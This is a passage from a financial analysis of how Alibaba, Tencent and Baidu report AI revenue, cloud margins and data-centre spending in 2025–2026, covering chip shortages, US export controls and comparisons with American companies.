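Tencent decides which products to exclude, and it has already changed the list. In the March quarter it named Hunyuan (also called Hy), Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, the coding tool CodeBuddy and the agent tool QClaw. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) for the June quarter dropped QClaw and added Xiaowei, an AI agent inside WeChat. Tencent also began to describe the new products as "primarily" those on the list, so it may also exclude products it doesn't name.

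The change seems to have made little difference to the comparison. Tencent reported that profit excluding new AI products grew 2% from the March quarter to the June quarter, reaching RMB 86.1 billion. That implies RMB 84.4 billion for the March quarter, the same figure it originally published under the old list.

Shared costs are a bigger problem. Tencent uses Hunyuan in Yuanbao and WorkBuddy, and also in its games, for example to create virtual teammates and check code. Suppose it spends RMB 5 billion on a model in one quarter, and a fifth of the model's use is in games. If Tencent charges the whole amount to new AI products, its existing businesses will appear to earn RMB 1 billion more than if it split the cost according to use. In its footnotes, Tencent names the products but gives no rule for splitting shared costs.

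Profit from Tencent's existing businesses would probably still have grown in the September quarter if the company had defined the cost of new AI products differently. If RMB 3 billion of the RMB 15.2 billion assigned to those products belonged to the existing businesses instead, and none of the previous year's cost did, their profit would have grown about 4% rather than 8%. Eliminating the growth would take roughly RMB 6 billion, or two fifths of the total. Research spending, which does not depend on Tencent's definition, also rose by close to the same amount as the cost of new AI products.

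The exclusion could also make new products look less profitable than they are. Lau told investors in November that AI might noticeably increase WeChat's existing revenue, and that this should become clear within six to twelve months. If Xiaowei sends more shoppers to stores inside WeChat, Tencent might count the extra fees and advertising as income from its existing businesses while counting Xiaowei's costs under new AI products. Xiaowei could then appear to lose money even if it added to Tencent's total profit.

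## Whether AI revenue earns a profit

Alibaba's cloud business earned RMB 8.8 billion in the September 2026 quarter, while the division that develops its AI models and runs the Qwen app lost RMB 10.5 billion. The cloud business sells computing power and models to companies. The Qwen app has attracted hundreds of millions of users but brings in little revenue. Baidu and Tencent publish less, but their figures suggest a similar divide between business customers and consumers.

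### Alibaba's cloud margin

Alibaba's cloud division earned RMB 3.9 billion on revenue of RMB 43.3 billion in the December quarter, a margin of 9.0%, down from 9.9% a year earlier. Over that year, quarterly revenue rose by RMB 11.5 billion and profit by RMB 0.8 billion, so Alibaba kept 6.7% of the added revenue as profit.

Margins then improved quickly. The table is in billions of RMB, with year-earlier figures in brackets. The December and June figures come from Alibaba's results announcements for those quarters, the March figures from its *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results*, and the September figures from EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). The year-earlier September figures are estimated from the published growth rates.

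| Quarter | Revenue | Growth | Adjusted EBITA | Margin | Margin on added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 43.3 (31.7) | 36% | 3.9 (3.1) | 9.0% (9.9%) | 6.7% |
| March 2026 | 41.6 (30.1) | 38% | 3.8 (2.4) | 9.1% (8.0%) | 12.0% |
| June 2026 | 48.4 (33.4) | 45% | 5.6 (2.4) | 11.6% (7.2%) | 21% |
| September 2026 | 61.0 (39.9) | 53% | 8.8 (4.0) | 14.5% (10.0%) | 23% |

By June, Alibaba's cloud revenue was growing faster, and each extra RMB 100 of it brought in more than RMB 20 of profit. The December figures had given some support to the view that Alibaba was sacrificing profit for cloud growth, but that was no longer a fair description.

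From June the division also includes T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer. Alibaba restated the year-earlier figures to include it, so each row compares the same businesses in both years. But some of the jump in margin between March and June could come from adding T-Head rather than from better cloud results. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, credited "operating leverage", meaning that revenue grew faster than largely fixed costs.

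Eddie Wu wants the margin to reach 20% by 2030 and hopes outside revenue will reach $100 billion by then, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The two targets are consistent, because if Alibaba kept earning 23% on added revenue, its average margin would reach 20% at annual revenue of a little over $100 billion. That would require several more years of margins as good as those of mid-2026, when computing power was scarce and expensive.

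Wu also expects Alibaba to recover the cost of its AI computing equipment within three years. To do that, RMB 10 billion of servers would have to earn about RMB 3.3 billion a year after running costs. With depreciation of RMB 2 billion a year, they would add RMB 1.3 billion to annual profit. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because Alibaba's division results don't show how much equipment the cloud business uses. The claim also excludes the cost of developing the models that run on the servers.

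#### Adding the cost of the models

Alibaba's cloud division had revenue of RMB 48.4 billion in the June quarter, of which roughly RMB 13 billion came from other parts of Alibaba. When Alibaba's AI laboratories rent computing power from the cloud division, a higher internal price raises the cloud division's profit and increases the laboratories' loss by the same amount. Adding the two divisions' results together removes that effect.

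| Adjusted EBITA, in RMB billion | June 2025 | June 2026 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chips | 2.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| AI laboratories and applications | −3.2 | −13.9 | −3.4 | −10.5 |
| Together | −0.8 | −8.2 | +0.6 | −1.7 |

On this broader measure, Alibaba was still losing money on AI in September 2026. The combined figure understates AI's losses because it includes profit from ordinary storage and computing. But the loss shrank by RMB 6.6 billion in three months. About half of the improvement came from the cloud and half from a smaller loss at the laboratories.

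### How much cloud revenue comes from AI

Until 2026 Alibaba reported a growth rate for its AI products but not the amount of revenue. In the December quarter it reported "triple-digit" growth for the tenth quarter in a row, meaning that revenue had at least doubled from a year earlier each time. That description fits a business growing from RMB 100 million to RMB 200 million as well as one growing from RMB 10 billion to RMB 20 billion. It can also hide a slowdown, because 900% and 101% are both triple-digit growth.

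Alibaba published amounts for the next three quarters. AI products brought in RMB 9.0 billion in the March quarter, or 30% of cloud revenue from outside customers. In the June quarter they brought in RMB 12.4 billion, or 35%, an annual rate of more than RMB 49.5 billion, according to 快马财媒's *净利大降7成，阿里被AI拉下了水* (2026). They brought in RMB 17.9 billion in the September quarter, according to 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026). That was probably about 38% of cloud revenue from outside customers.

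Since AI revenue at least doubled each year, these amounts imply that it was at most RMB 9.0 billion in the September quarter of 2025 and at most RMB 2.2 billion in the September quarter of 2023, when the run of triple-digit growth began. If it rose steadily, it was no more than about RMB 9 billion in the December quarter of 2025, around a fifth of the cloud division's revenue. In that case, AI products supplied roughly RMB 4 billion to RMB 9 billion of the division's RMB 11.5 billion growth, and the rest came from ordinary cloud services or sales within Alibaba.

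AI revenue can also overstate Alibaba's gains. When a customer replaces ordinary servers with AI chips, AI revenue rises, but Alibaba gains only the difference between the old bill and the new one. One-off equipment sales could inflate cloud growth too, though they didn't in September, when revenue from outside customers grew 64%, or 67% without equipment sales.

#### Profit on AI products

Alibaba doesn't report a separate profit for its AI products, but they appear to have made money, based on the September figures. The rest of the cloud division had revenue of about RMB 43 billion. If that revenue earned a 10% margin, as the whole division did a year earlier, AI products made about RMB 4.5 billion, a margin of 25%. AI products would have only broken even if the rest of the division had earned a margin of more than 20%. That is possible, because ordinary computing had also become more expensive,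 but the margin would have had to double in a year.

The same test is inconclusive for the December quarter, when AI products may have made a small profit or a small loss. If the rest of the division earned a margin of about 11%, which is close to the division's overall margin a year earlier, AI products would have broken even.

### Baidu's and Tencent's business customers

Revenue from Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure rose to RMB 5.8 billion in the December quarter from RMB 4.2 billion in the previous quarter. Baidu did not give the amount behind the 143% growth in subscription revenue from its AI chips, so that figure has the same weakness as Alibaba's triple-digit growth. Cloud revenue kept rising and reached about RMB 8.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, almost double the amount a year earlier.

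Baidu doesn't disclose whether this business is profitable, and its total costs give mixed evidence. From the September to the December quarter of 2025, revenue rose by RMB 1.6 billion, about as much as AI cloud revenue, while cost of revenue stayed flat. But Baidu had just written down its equipment and reduced its depreciation, so the flat costs don't show that the expansion was very profitable. In the March 2026 quarter, its costs outside iQIYI rose by RMB 1.5 billion while revenue barely changed. Some of Baidu's cloud sales may be profitable, but they earn much less than the advertising they are replacing.

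Tencent Cloud was already profitable, and revenue from business services grew 22% in the December quarter. Tencent's managers said tight supplies of memory and processors had allowed higher prices, and that short-video companies and AI video generation had increased demand for processing and streaming video. But Tencent was using its AI chips first for its own Hunyuan models and new AI products, which left fewer to rent out.

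Tencent's managers also compared how profitable different AI sales are on the March call, according to Dolphin Research's summary. They said renting out bare chips brings low prices and thin margins, because one company's chips are much like another's. Selling access to a model, charged by the token (a small unit of text that the model reads or writes), earns more, and complete platforms and software earn the most. If the managers are right, Baidu's fast-growing chip rentals are at the less profitable end of the market, and it will need to sell more models and software to raise its margins.

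### Why cloud prices rose

Chinese cloud prices had long been low, but several companies raised them in March 2026, Alibaba by as much as 34%. Suppliers were favouring the largest buyers, so smaller customers could no longer rely on buying their own servers instead of using the cloud.

The shortage extended beyond AI chips. An AI agent's model runs on a specialised chip, but the agent also relies heavily on ordinary processors and memory when it writes a program or works through a set of files. Tencent's managers said demand had risen for processors, memory and both main types of storage drive. This made standard cloud services more expensive to supply, even to customers with no interest in AI. Alibaba later cited higher chip component prices as one reason its capital expenditure had increased.

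Higher prices don't necessarily mean higher margins. For example, a service that sells for RMB 100 and costs RMB 91 to supply earns a profit of RMB 9, a 9% margin. If the price and the cost both rise by RMB 10, the profit is still RMB 9 and the margin slips to 8%. If only the price rises by RMB 10, the profit more than doubles to RMB 19 and the margin reaches 17%. Tencent's managers described their price increases as passing on higher costs, which is closer to the first case.

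Alibaba's results look more like the second. Its cloud margin rose from 9.1% in the March quarter, when the new prices had barely taken effect, to 14.5% in the September quarter. An average price rise of about 6% with no change in costs would have been enough to do this. But higher prices were probably not the only cause, since Alibaba was also using more of its own chips and spreading its fixed costs over more sales.

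Part of the gain may not last. Alibaba can charge more for every machine it owns, including those it bought before memory became expensive, while the cost of newer machines reduces profit gradually through depreciation. If supply recovers and prices fall, Alibaba will still be depreciating equipment it bought at peak prices. At September's margin, a price cut of about 15% with no change in costs would eliminate the cloud division's profit.

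The other two companies don't show the same improvement. Tencent's gross margin on payments and cloud computing was 51% in the December quarter, up four percentage points from a year earlier, but that was before the March increases. In the September 2026 quarter, gross profit from the two businesses grew by RMB 2.3 billion, about half as much as in the December quarter, though weaker results in payments could have hidden a gain in the cloud. Baidu's gross margin fell in early 2026, but the loss of advertising revenue would have lowered it even if cloud margins were improving.

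### Consumer apps and their users

Alibaba connected the Qwen app to its shopping, food delivery, travel and payment services in January 2026, so people could ask it to order a meal or book a ticket. It then used its Chinese New Year campaign to encourage them to try this. By the end of February, about 140 million people had made a first purchase or booking through the app's AI features, and Alibaba reported more than 300 million monthly users across all platforms that month.

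The campaign clearly attracted people, but a first purchase doesn't show that they came back. Alibaba gained 140 million first-time buyers in a matter of weeks, then another 110 million in almost six months, for a total of 250 million by the time of its August results. That total can't fall, even if most of the early users have left. Repeat purchases, or the share of February's users who were still active in June, would be much better evidence that the promotion had worked.

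Baidu's Ernie Assistant had 202 million monthly users in December 2025, fewer than Qwen had two months later. QuestMobile counted 419 million for ByteDance's Doubao in September 2026. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different months and the companies' own counts may not match an outside firm's. Tencent had also promoted Yuanbao during the winter, but by November it had cut spending on the app after disappointing results. Tencent already had 1.4 billion WeChat users, but access to them was evidently not enough to make Yuanbao succeed.

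Alibaba's division for AI laboratories and applications had revenue of RMB 4.4 billion in the September quarter, up 51%, and a loss about three times as large as a year earlier. If Qwen still had 300 million monthly users, that revenue would come to about RMB 5 per user per month and the loss to about RMB 12. The RMB 5 overstates what consumers pay, because the division also sells QwenWork, an AI agent for offices. The loss includes the cost of developing new models, so Alibaba would not save RMB 12 for each user who left.

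The division's revenue rose by a third between the June and September quarters, while its costs fell from RMB 17.2 billion to RMB 14.9 billion. 定焦One's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026) described how Alibaba spent heavily at the start of the year to win users for the Qwen app, then shifted its focus to more valuable uses such as office work, images and video. Alibaba said demand for AI agents had driven the revenue growth. The extra revenue therefore seems to have come largely from people using AI for work, though Alibaba didn't separate office customers from consumers.

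### Whether revenue follows use

Tencent's managers expected revenue from new AI products to follow the spending, as it had at Tencent Cloud. Social networks and search engines also spent years building an audience before they earned much from it. Once they had built the service, each extra user cost them very little, so almost all the advertising revenue from that user was profit.

饶 pointed out that Qwen needs more computing power when people use it more often or give it harder tasks, so a larger audience does not necessarily bring more profit. Suppose serving each user costs RMB 3 a month and one user in twenty subscribes. Each subscriber would have to pay RMB 60 a month to cover everyone's use. Doubling the number of users would double both the subscriptions and the computing bill. To make a profit, the company would need cheaper computing, a larger share of paying users or another source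 of revenue.

#### Who pays

Baidu's experience suggests that adding AI to a product doesn't quickly bring in more money from its users. The company's AI applications, which include online storage and a document library, earned RMB 10.2 billion in 2025, only 5% more than in 2024, even though people were already paying for some of them. AI cloud infrastructure grew 34% over the same period.

The lack of AI subscriptions in China may have more to do with the number of free alternatives than with a general unwillingness to pay. Chinese consumers pay for some online services, and Tencent's music subscribers and revenue per subscriber both grew in the December quarter. Listeners who want particular songs may have to pay for them, but someone who dislikes Qwen's subscription price can ask Doubao the same question for free.

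Companies are more willing than consumers to pay for AI. Accio, Alibaba's AI tool for businesses that trade across borders, had 100,000 paying companies in the September quarter, twice as many as three months before, according to 程. The number of customers on Model Studio, where Alibaba sells access to its models, grew eightfold in the year to March 2026, but Alibaba didn't say how much they spent. A business can compare the price of an AI tool with the staff time it saves, so it can justify a monthly bill more easily than a consumer can.

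Alibaba could also earn money from Qwen without charging its users, by collecting commission when they shop. That would raise profit only if Qwen brought in purchases they would not otherwise have made. If someone orders lunch through Qwen instead of Taobao, Alibaba earns the same commission but also pays to run the AI.

#### Open-weight models

Developers can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. By January 2026, they had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Any cloud company can offer an open-weight model to its customers without paying to develop it, which makes it hard for the original developer to charge much more than the cost of computing.

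This hurts the business of selling models more than that of renting out computers. In August Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they would take up 2.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has. Most companies that want to use the model therefore need to rent machines, and Alibaba can profit from that even if the model is free. Alibaba benefits less if they rent from Tencent or Baidu.

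Alibaba seems to have become less willing to give away its best models. EconoTimes reported in November that the company had kept the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, private and promised smaller Qwen4 models. Keeping the model closed stops competitors from selling identical access, but customers can still choose another company's free model if it is good enough for the job.

### Demand in late 2026

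There were some doubts about demand in the summer. 虎嗅's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) argued that most of the year's growth in AI revenue worldwide had come from agents that write software and carry out office tasks, with a smaller part from video, and that growth had slowed in July. Some people believed that most programmers who wanted AI coding tools already had them, while others thought that AI for office work was only getting started. The commentary gave no figures for the slowdown, so it is better evidence of investors' worries than of customers' behaviour.

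Alibaba's results for July to September show no such slowdown. AI product revenue rose 45% from the June quarter, after rising 38% the quarter before. Wu predicted in August that cloud growth would accelerate and profitability would improve, Chan reported, and both happened. Customers also paid more in advance for cloud services, which they would have little reason to do if they expected computing power to become cheap and plentiful.

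In November Wu lowered his forecast for the next year's cloud growth from 50% to between 30% and 45%. He attributed the cut to uncertain supplies and new export controls on computing technology, not to a lack of customers. A shortage could keep prices and margins high even while it slows sales. It also makes demand harder to judge, because customers who fear they won't get enough computing power may reserve more than they need.

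Alibaba's AI revenue also depends on whether its customers can keep paying. Alibaba said demand was coming from AI laboratories that train and run models, and from internet, car, robotics, finance and biotechnology companies. A bank that uses AI to process loans can pay for it out of the money it saves. An AI laboratory that gives its chatbot away may be paying its cloud bill with investors' money, and would have to cut back if they stopped investing. Alibaba has not said how much of its AI revenue comes from each group.

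## How much goes into data centres, and what limits it

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had lower capital expenditure in the December quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, so higher data-centre spending can't explain that quarter's weak profits. Spending jumped in 2026, when Alibaba and Tencent together spent RMB 120 billion in the June quarter and RMB 132 billion in the September quarter, each more than double the amount a year earlier. A shortage of advanced chips had held Tencent back in 2025, and by November 2026 new US restrictions were threatening to slow its work on new models.

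### Capital expenditure since late 2024

The table is in billions of RMB, and a dash marks a figure that is left out. Alibaba's figure for September 2025 is an estimate based on the 60% growth that 金融界 reported a year later, and Baidu's for June 2026 is a commentator's estimate published by 虎嗅.

| Quarter | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 31.8 | 36.6 | 2.3 |
| March 2025 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 2.9 |
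| June 2025 | 38.7 | 19.1 | 3.8 |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | 13.0 | 3.4 |
| December 2025 | 29.0 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| March 2026 | – | 31.9 | – |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | 52.8 | 6 to 8 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | 81.4 | – |

Most of this money goes on AI and cloud computing. Alibaba said it spent about RMB 120 billion on them in the year to September 2025, out of total capital expenditure of RMB 127 billion. The commentator in 虎嗅 thought that at least 80% of what Alibaba and Tencent spent in the June 2026 quarter was directly related to AI, but did not explain how he got that figure.

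Alibaba and Baidu count capital expenditure as the cash they pay during a quarter, while Tencent counts the value of what it acquires and reports its payments separately. In the September 2026 quarter, Tencent's capital expenditure was RMB 81.4 billion but it paid only RMB 65.1 billion, according to 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*. In the June quarter it paid RMB 59.3 billion, more than the RMB 52.8 billion of capital expenditure in the table. Its payments therefore rose by 10% between the two quarters, while its reported capital expenditure rose by 54%.

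### Why data centres did not cause the December squeeze

Alibaba's capital expenditure fell 9% in the December quarter, or 19% excluding land and office campuses. Tencent's total fell 46%. Its operating capital expenditure, which is mostly computing equipment, fell 51% to RMB 16.9 billion. Baidu's capital expenditure fell by about an eighth.

Tencent's fall looks especially steep because the quarter used for comparison, the last of 2024, accounted for almost half of that year's capital expenditure. Alibaba's spending, however, was also lower than in either of the two previous quarters, so its decline did not depend on the quarter chosen for comparison.

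Even a large increase in spending would have had little immediate effect on profit. If Alibaba had spent the whole RMB 29.0 billion on servers with a five-year life and switched them on at the start of the quarter, depreciation would have been about RMB 1.5 billion for the quarter, while adjusted EBITA fell by RMB 31.5 billion.

Earlier purchases reduced profit through depreciation, which rose by about RMB 3.5 billion at Alibaba and by RMB 2.1 billion at Tencent, from RMB 5.8 billion to RMB 7.9 billion. At Baidu, depreciation fell because of the write-down. Data centres were therefore a small cost in that quarter, and Alibaba more than recovered its part of that cost from cloud customers. The claim that AI was squeezing profits was better supported for spending on models and marketing.

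### The shortage of advanced chips

Companies train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most advanced ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell that to China too.

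Tencent's capital expenditure fell by half between the March and September quarters of 2025. In November its executives said that spending for the year would be below their guidance but above the 2024 level (Wallstreetcn, *Tencent conference call*, 2025). Spending for the year came to RMB 79.2 billion, only 3% more than in 2024. Lau told reporters that Tencent had spent less than it expected because it had struggled to get advanced AI chips (Mo and Kim, *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026*, 2026).

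Some evidence supports Lau's account, although a company that had become cautious about AI could give the same explanation. In November 2025 Tencent's managers said that chip supply was limiting the cloud business's growth in mainland China, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. A year later Tencent gave more of its computing power to outside customers, and cloud revenue growth reached 35%. Tencent attributed this growth to both the extra capacity and demand for WorkBuddy.

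The shortage can't be the whole explanation. Alibaba faced the same export controls and spent RMB 124 billion in 2025, more than one and a half times as much as Tencent. Wallstreetcn also described Tencent's stock of GPUs as "currently sufficient" in its headline. Tencent probably had enough chips for its own products that year, but not enough to rent out as many as customers wanted. It could have bought more Chinese chips sooner, but its managers mainly wanted the best available chips for training, which were the hardest to buy.

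### Ways round the shortage

In March 2026 Tencent's managers named three sources of extra computing power: high-end foreign chips that had become available again, Chinese chips, and rented capacity. They expected deliveries to speed up in the second half of the year, according to Dolphin Research. The foreign chips probably included Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. The US government had said in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

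#### Chinese chips

Chinese chips are a better substitute in inference, the work of answering users' requests, than in training. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so slow chips or slow connections between them delay the whole job. Inference is easier to divide because a company can spread separate requests across many cheaper chips, and the cost of each answer matters most.

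On the March call, Lau said training chips were extremely hard to design and manufacture, and that one or two suppliers earned most of the profit from them, whereas China had many suppliers of inference chips. By November Mitchell was more optimistic about what Chinese chips could do. He said they could run Hy4 flash, a small, efficient Tencent model, and were processing far more text than the company had thought possible a year before, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

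That improvement came partly from the model. A smaller model needs fewer calculations for each answer, so a company can get more work out of the same chip by redesigning its software. The improvement doesn't show that the chips are now good enough to train Tencent's largest models, and Lau did not say they were. He expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips eventually, but gave no date.

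#### Rented computing power

Tencent prefers to buy equipment rather than rent computing power, because rental prices include the supplier's profit. But its managers said it sometimes had to rent because of regulation and limited supplies. Tencent also used advanced Nvidia chips outside China, including the A100 and H100, for its overseas cloud and games businesses.

Rented computing power does not count as capital expenditure, so the first table understates how much the companies spend on AI computing. Tencent's accounts give some idea of the amounts. The company paid in advance for computing power and included these payments in its operating cash flow. Its published free cash flow figures with and without the prepayments differed by RMB 51 billion in the June 2026 quarter and RMB 86 billion in the September quarter.

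In the September quarter, Tencent prepaid more for computing power than it spent on capital expenditure. Adding the two would exaggerate its yearly spending, because a single prepayment can cover several years of use. Mitchell said Tencent had now secured long-term contracts, so prepayments should fall and might reverse in some quarters. Still, capital expenditure alone leaves out a large part of Tencent's commitment to AI.

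#### The US rule of November 2026

US controls on advanced AI chips used to concentrate on where the chips went, so a Chinese company could send its data to a data centre in another country, train a model there on Nvidia chips and bring back the result without importing any hardware. On 19 November 2026 the United States closed part of this route. A new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

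The evening before, Lau told investors that the restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power available to all Chinese companies, whether they rented it or built their own data centres abroad. He said training would suffer and Tencent's next model might take longer to release. He was less worried about inference, which Tencent could run on Chinese chips.

The rule could affect Alibaba's revenue sooner than Tencent's. If they can't get enough chips, Alibaba would have to turn away paying customers, while Tencent can delay a model that earns little so far. Wu had already cut his forecast for cloud growth, partly because of export controls. Both companies could also lose customers outside China, who can rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company.

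### T-Head and Kunlunxin

Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, had begun large-scale production of a GPU by March 2026. It also designs ordinary processors and chips for storage and networking. Alibaba said in August that more than 650 outside customers in over 20 industries had used T-Head's Zhenwu chips through its cloud. According to a headline carried with TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026), Alibaba expected a second-generation T-Head chip to enter production before the end of 2026.

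The number of customers shows that businesses will accept the chips, but a customer may have used them for a small test or for most of its work. Alibaba said the chips were suitable for both training and inference, but did not say how many it had installed or what share of its own models it had trained on them. Those figures would be much better evidence that T-Head could replace Nvidia.

Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, supplies chips for part of Baidu's AI cloud business, including the chip rentals that grew fast in the December quarter. In November 2025 Baidu announced two more Kunlunxin chips. The M100, due in 2026, is for inference, and the M300, due in 2027, is for both training and inference. Baidu has the most to gain from having its own cheap chips, because it has far less money than its rivals to spend on equipment.

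A company that designs its own chips avoids paying a supplier's profit. If a chip costs RMB 40,000 to make and sells for RMB 100,000, the company saves RMB 60,000 on each one, before paying its designers. Alibaba could therefore get more computing power than Tencent for the same money, so spending is an imperfect guide to computing power. But the saving depends on the kind of chip. Lau argued that suppliers' margins on inference chips were already low in China, which is one reason Tencent had not made its own chips a priority.

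Neither T-Head nor Kunlunxin owns a factory for advanced chips, so they depend on other companies to manufacture their designs. The US restricts the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Their chips free Alibaba and Baidu from relying on Nvidia, but the two designers have to compete with other Chinese designers for limited factory capacity.

### Why spending surged in 2026

Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% in the June 2026 quarter, from RMB 38.7 billion to RMB 67.7 billion. Alibaba gave three reasons besides general demand for AI: the timing of its purchases, additional ordinary processors to run AI agents, and higher prices for many chip components. It did not say how much each contributed.

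Alibaba's capital expenditure fell by about 25% in the next quarter, to RMB 50.5 billion, which gives some idea of the effect of timing. Over the two quarters together, the company spent RMB 118 billion, 68% more than the RMB 70 billion it spent a year earlier. If it had spread its purchases evenly across the two quarters in both years, the June quarter's increase would have been RMB 24 billion rather than RMB 29 billion. Timing therefore explains perhaps a sixth of the June quarter's increase and almost none of the growth over six months.

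Prices may explain much more of the 75% increase. The next table shows how much of it would remain after removing the effect of various hypothetical price rises.

| Average rise in equipment prices | Alibaba's June 2026 spending at year-earlier prices, RMB billion | Increase in equipment purchased |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 75% |
| 10% | 61.5 | 59% |
| 20% | 56.4 | 46% |
| 30% | 52.1 | 35% |
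| 50% | 45.1 | 17% |

Prices would have had to rise by 75% on average to account for the whole increase in spending. Some memory chip prices may have risen that much, but capital expenditure also pays for buildings, power supplies and Alibaba's own chips. Alibaba was almost certainly adding much more computing power than a year before, though the increase was smaller than the rise in spending.

Tencent's growth rates overstate the rise in its spending for a different reason. Its capital expenditure rose 527% to RMB 81.4 billion in the September quarter, but the year-earlier figure, RMB 13.0 billion, was its lowest for any quarter since late 2024. The increase from the December quarter of 2024, before the chip shortage began to hold Tencent back, was 123%. That is still far more than the growth in its revenue, which was about 20% over the same period.

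#### How long Tencent expects it to last

Mitchell said Tencent's payments for capital expenditure had been abnormally high in the June and September quarters. He thought they had peaked and would stay near that level through 2027 before probably declining. If Tencent keeps paying RMB 65 billion a quarter, it will pay about RMB 260 billion in 2027, more than three times its capital expenditure in 2025.

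Lau also expected equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028, so Tencent could save money by waiting. For example, if a server lasts five years and its price falls from RMB 10 million now to RMB 7 million in 2028, it would cost RMB 2 million a year if bought now and RMB 1.4 million a year if bought in 2028. A competitor that waited could then charge its customers less than Tencent. Tencent would still do better to buy now if it can earn enough from the server in the first two years, or if it would permanently lose customers by waiting.

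Lau answered that Tencent needs the equipment to launch its AI businesses and can then use it to train one model after another. He said the efficiency of training and inference was doubling every year, so the same data centre would produce more over time. The owner of a data centre benefits from this only if demand keeps up. If efficiency doubles and customers use only 50% more, Tencent will need a quarter less equipment than it has.

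### Alibaba's RMB 380 billion plan

In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest at least RMB 380 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Spread evenly, that would be about RMB 32 billion a quarter, close to what it was already spending. In November 2025 Wu called the plan "a bit conservative" and said he did not expect an AI bubble in the next three years, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. By May 2026 he expected Alibaba to spend far more than planned.

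The figures support him. Alibaba spent RMB 217 billion from April 2025 to September 2026, excluding the March 2026 quarter. If it continued at the September quarter's pace until March 2028, the total would reach at least RMB 520 billion, more than a third above the plan. Some of this would go to offices and other purposes, but these have been a small share of Alibaba's capital expenditure.

The original figure is therefore now a poor guide to Alibaba's spending. Alibaba set it as a minimum, before AI agents increased demand for ordinary processors and before memory prices rose. A larger total also may not buy proportionally more computing power, since some of the extra money is paying for more expensive parts.

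### ByteDance and the American companies

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, is private and does not publish full accounts. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital expenditure of about RMB 160 billion for 2026. The 虎嗅 commentator guessed in August that it was spending at least as much as Tencent, which would mean more than RMB 50 billion a quarter. Either figure would put its spending in the same range as Alibaba's and Tencent's, and far above Baidu's.

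The largest American companies spend several times as much. The table gives yearly rates. The Chinese figures are twice the capital expenditure of the six months to September 2026. The figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are the forecasts they gave early in 2026, as a share of their 2025 revenue. Microsoft's figure is four times its spending in the December quarter of 2025.

| | Yearly capital expenditure, $ billion | Share of revenue |
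|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 35 | 22% |
| Tencent | 40 | 33% |
| Amazon | about 200 | 28% |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 43% to 46% |
| Microsoft | 150 | 46% |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 57% to 67% |

The comparison is rough. The American companies' revenue was growing, so their spending would be a somewhat lower share of 2026 revenue if they kept to these forecasts. Microsoft's figure includes equipment on long leases, and Amazon's includes warehouses. Amazon also has a large, low-margin shopping business, as Alibaba does, so its share is the fairest comparison for Alibaba's.

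Tencent and Alibaba spend far less than the American companies in dollars, but the gap is much smaller as a share of revenue. Tencent's capital expenditure was a larger share of its revenue than Amazon's, and in the September quarter alone it reached 39%. Baidu's capital expenditure was tiny compared with its rivals', but in the first half of 2026 it was more than 19% of revenue, not far below Alibaba's share.

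### Too much or too little

The argument that Chinese companies spend too little is based on demand they can't meet. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in the September quarter, and Wu blamed limited supply when he lowered his forecast. Tencent's cloud business grew faster once it had more chips to rent out. If companies can sell new computing power at a profit as soon as they install it, they should want more.

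The comparison with American companies is also weaker support for higher spending than it seems, because it leaves out how much customers pay for AI. The four American companies were spending at a combined yearly rate of about $655 billion, nearly five times the $139 billion that Rhodium Group expected 13 listed Chinese companies to spend on AI in 2026. But Rhodium also estimated that all Chinese AI models together earned only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Relative to what models earned, the Chinese companies were therefore spending at least twice as much as the American ones. They would need faster growth in AI revenue or large gains elsewhere, such as in advertising, to earn the same return.

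Competition could push the companies to spend too much even if each acts sensibly. The 虎嗅 commentator argued that whichever of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance cut back first would fall behind the other two, so the race was unlikely to stop within a year. But if all three add enough computing power to win the same customers, some of it will sit idle or they will have to cut prices. The chip shortage has so far prevented this by limiting how much each can add.

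Alibaba's spending is the easier of the two to defend, because customers were already paying for most of the equipment it had installed. In the September quarter its cloud division had revenue of RMB 61.0 billion and a rising margin, while the whole company's capital expenditure was RMB 50.5 billion. The main risk is that equipment prices will fall soon after Alibaba has bought so much.

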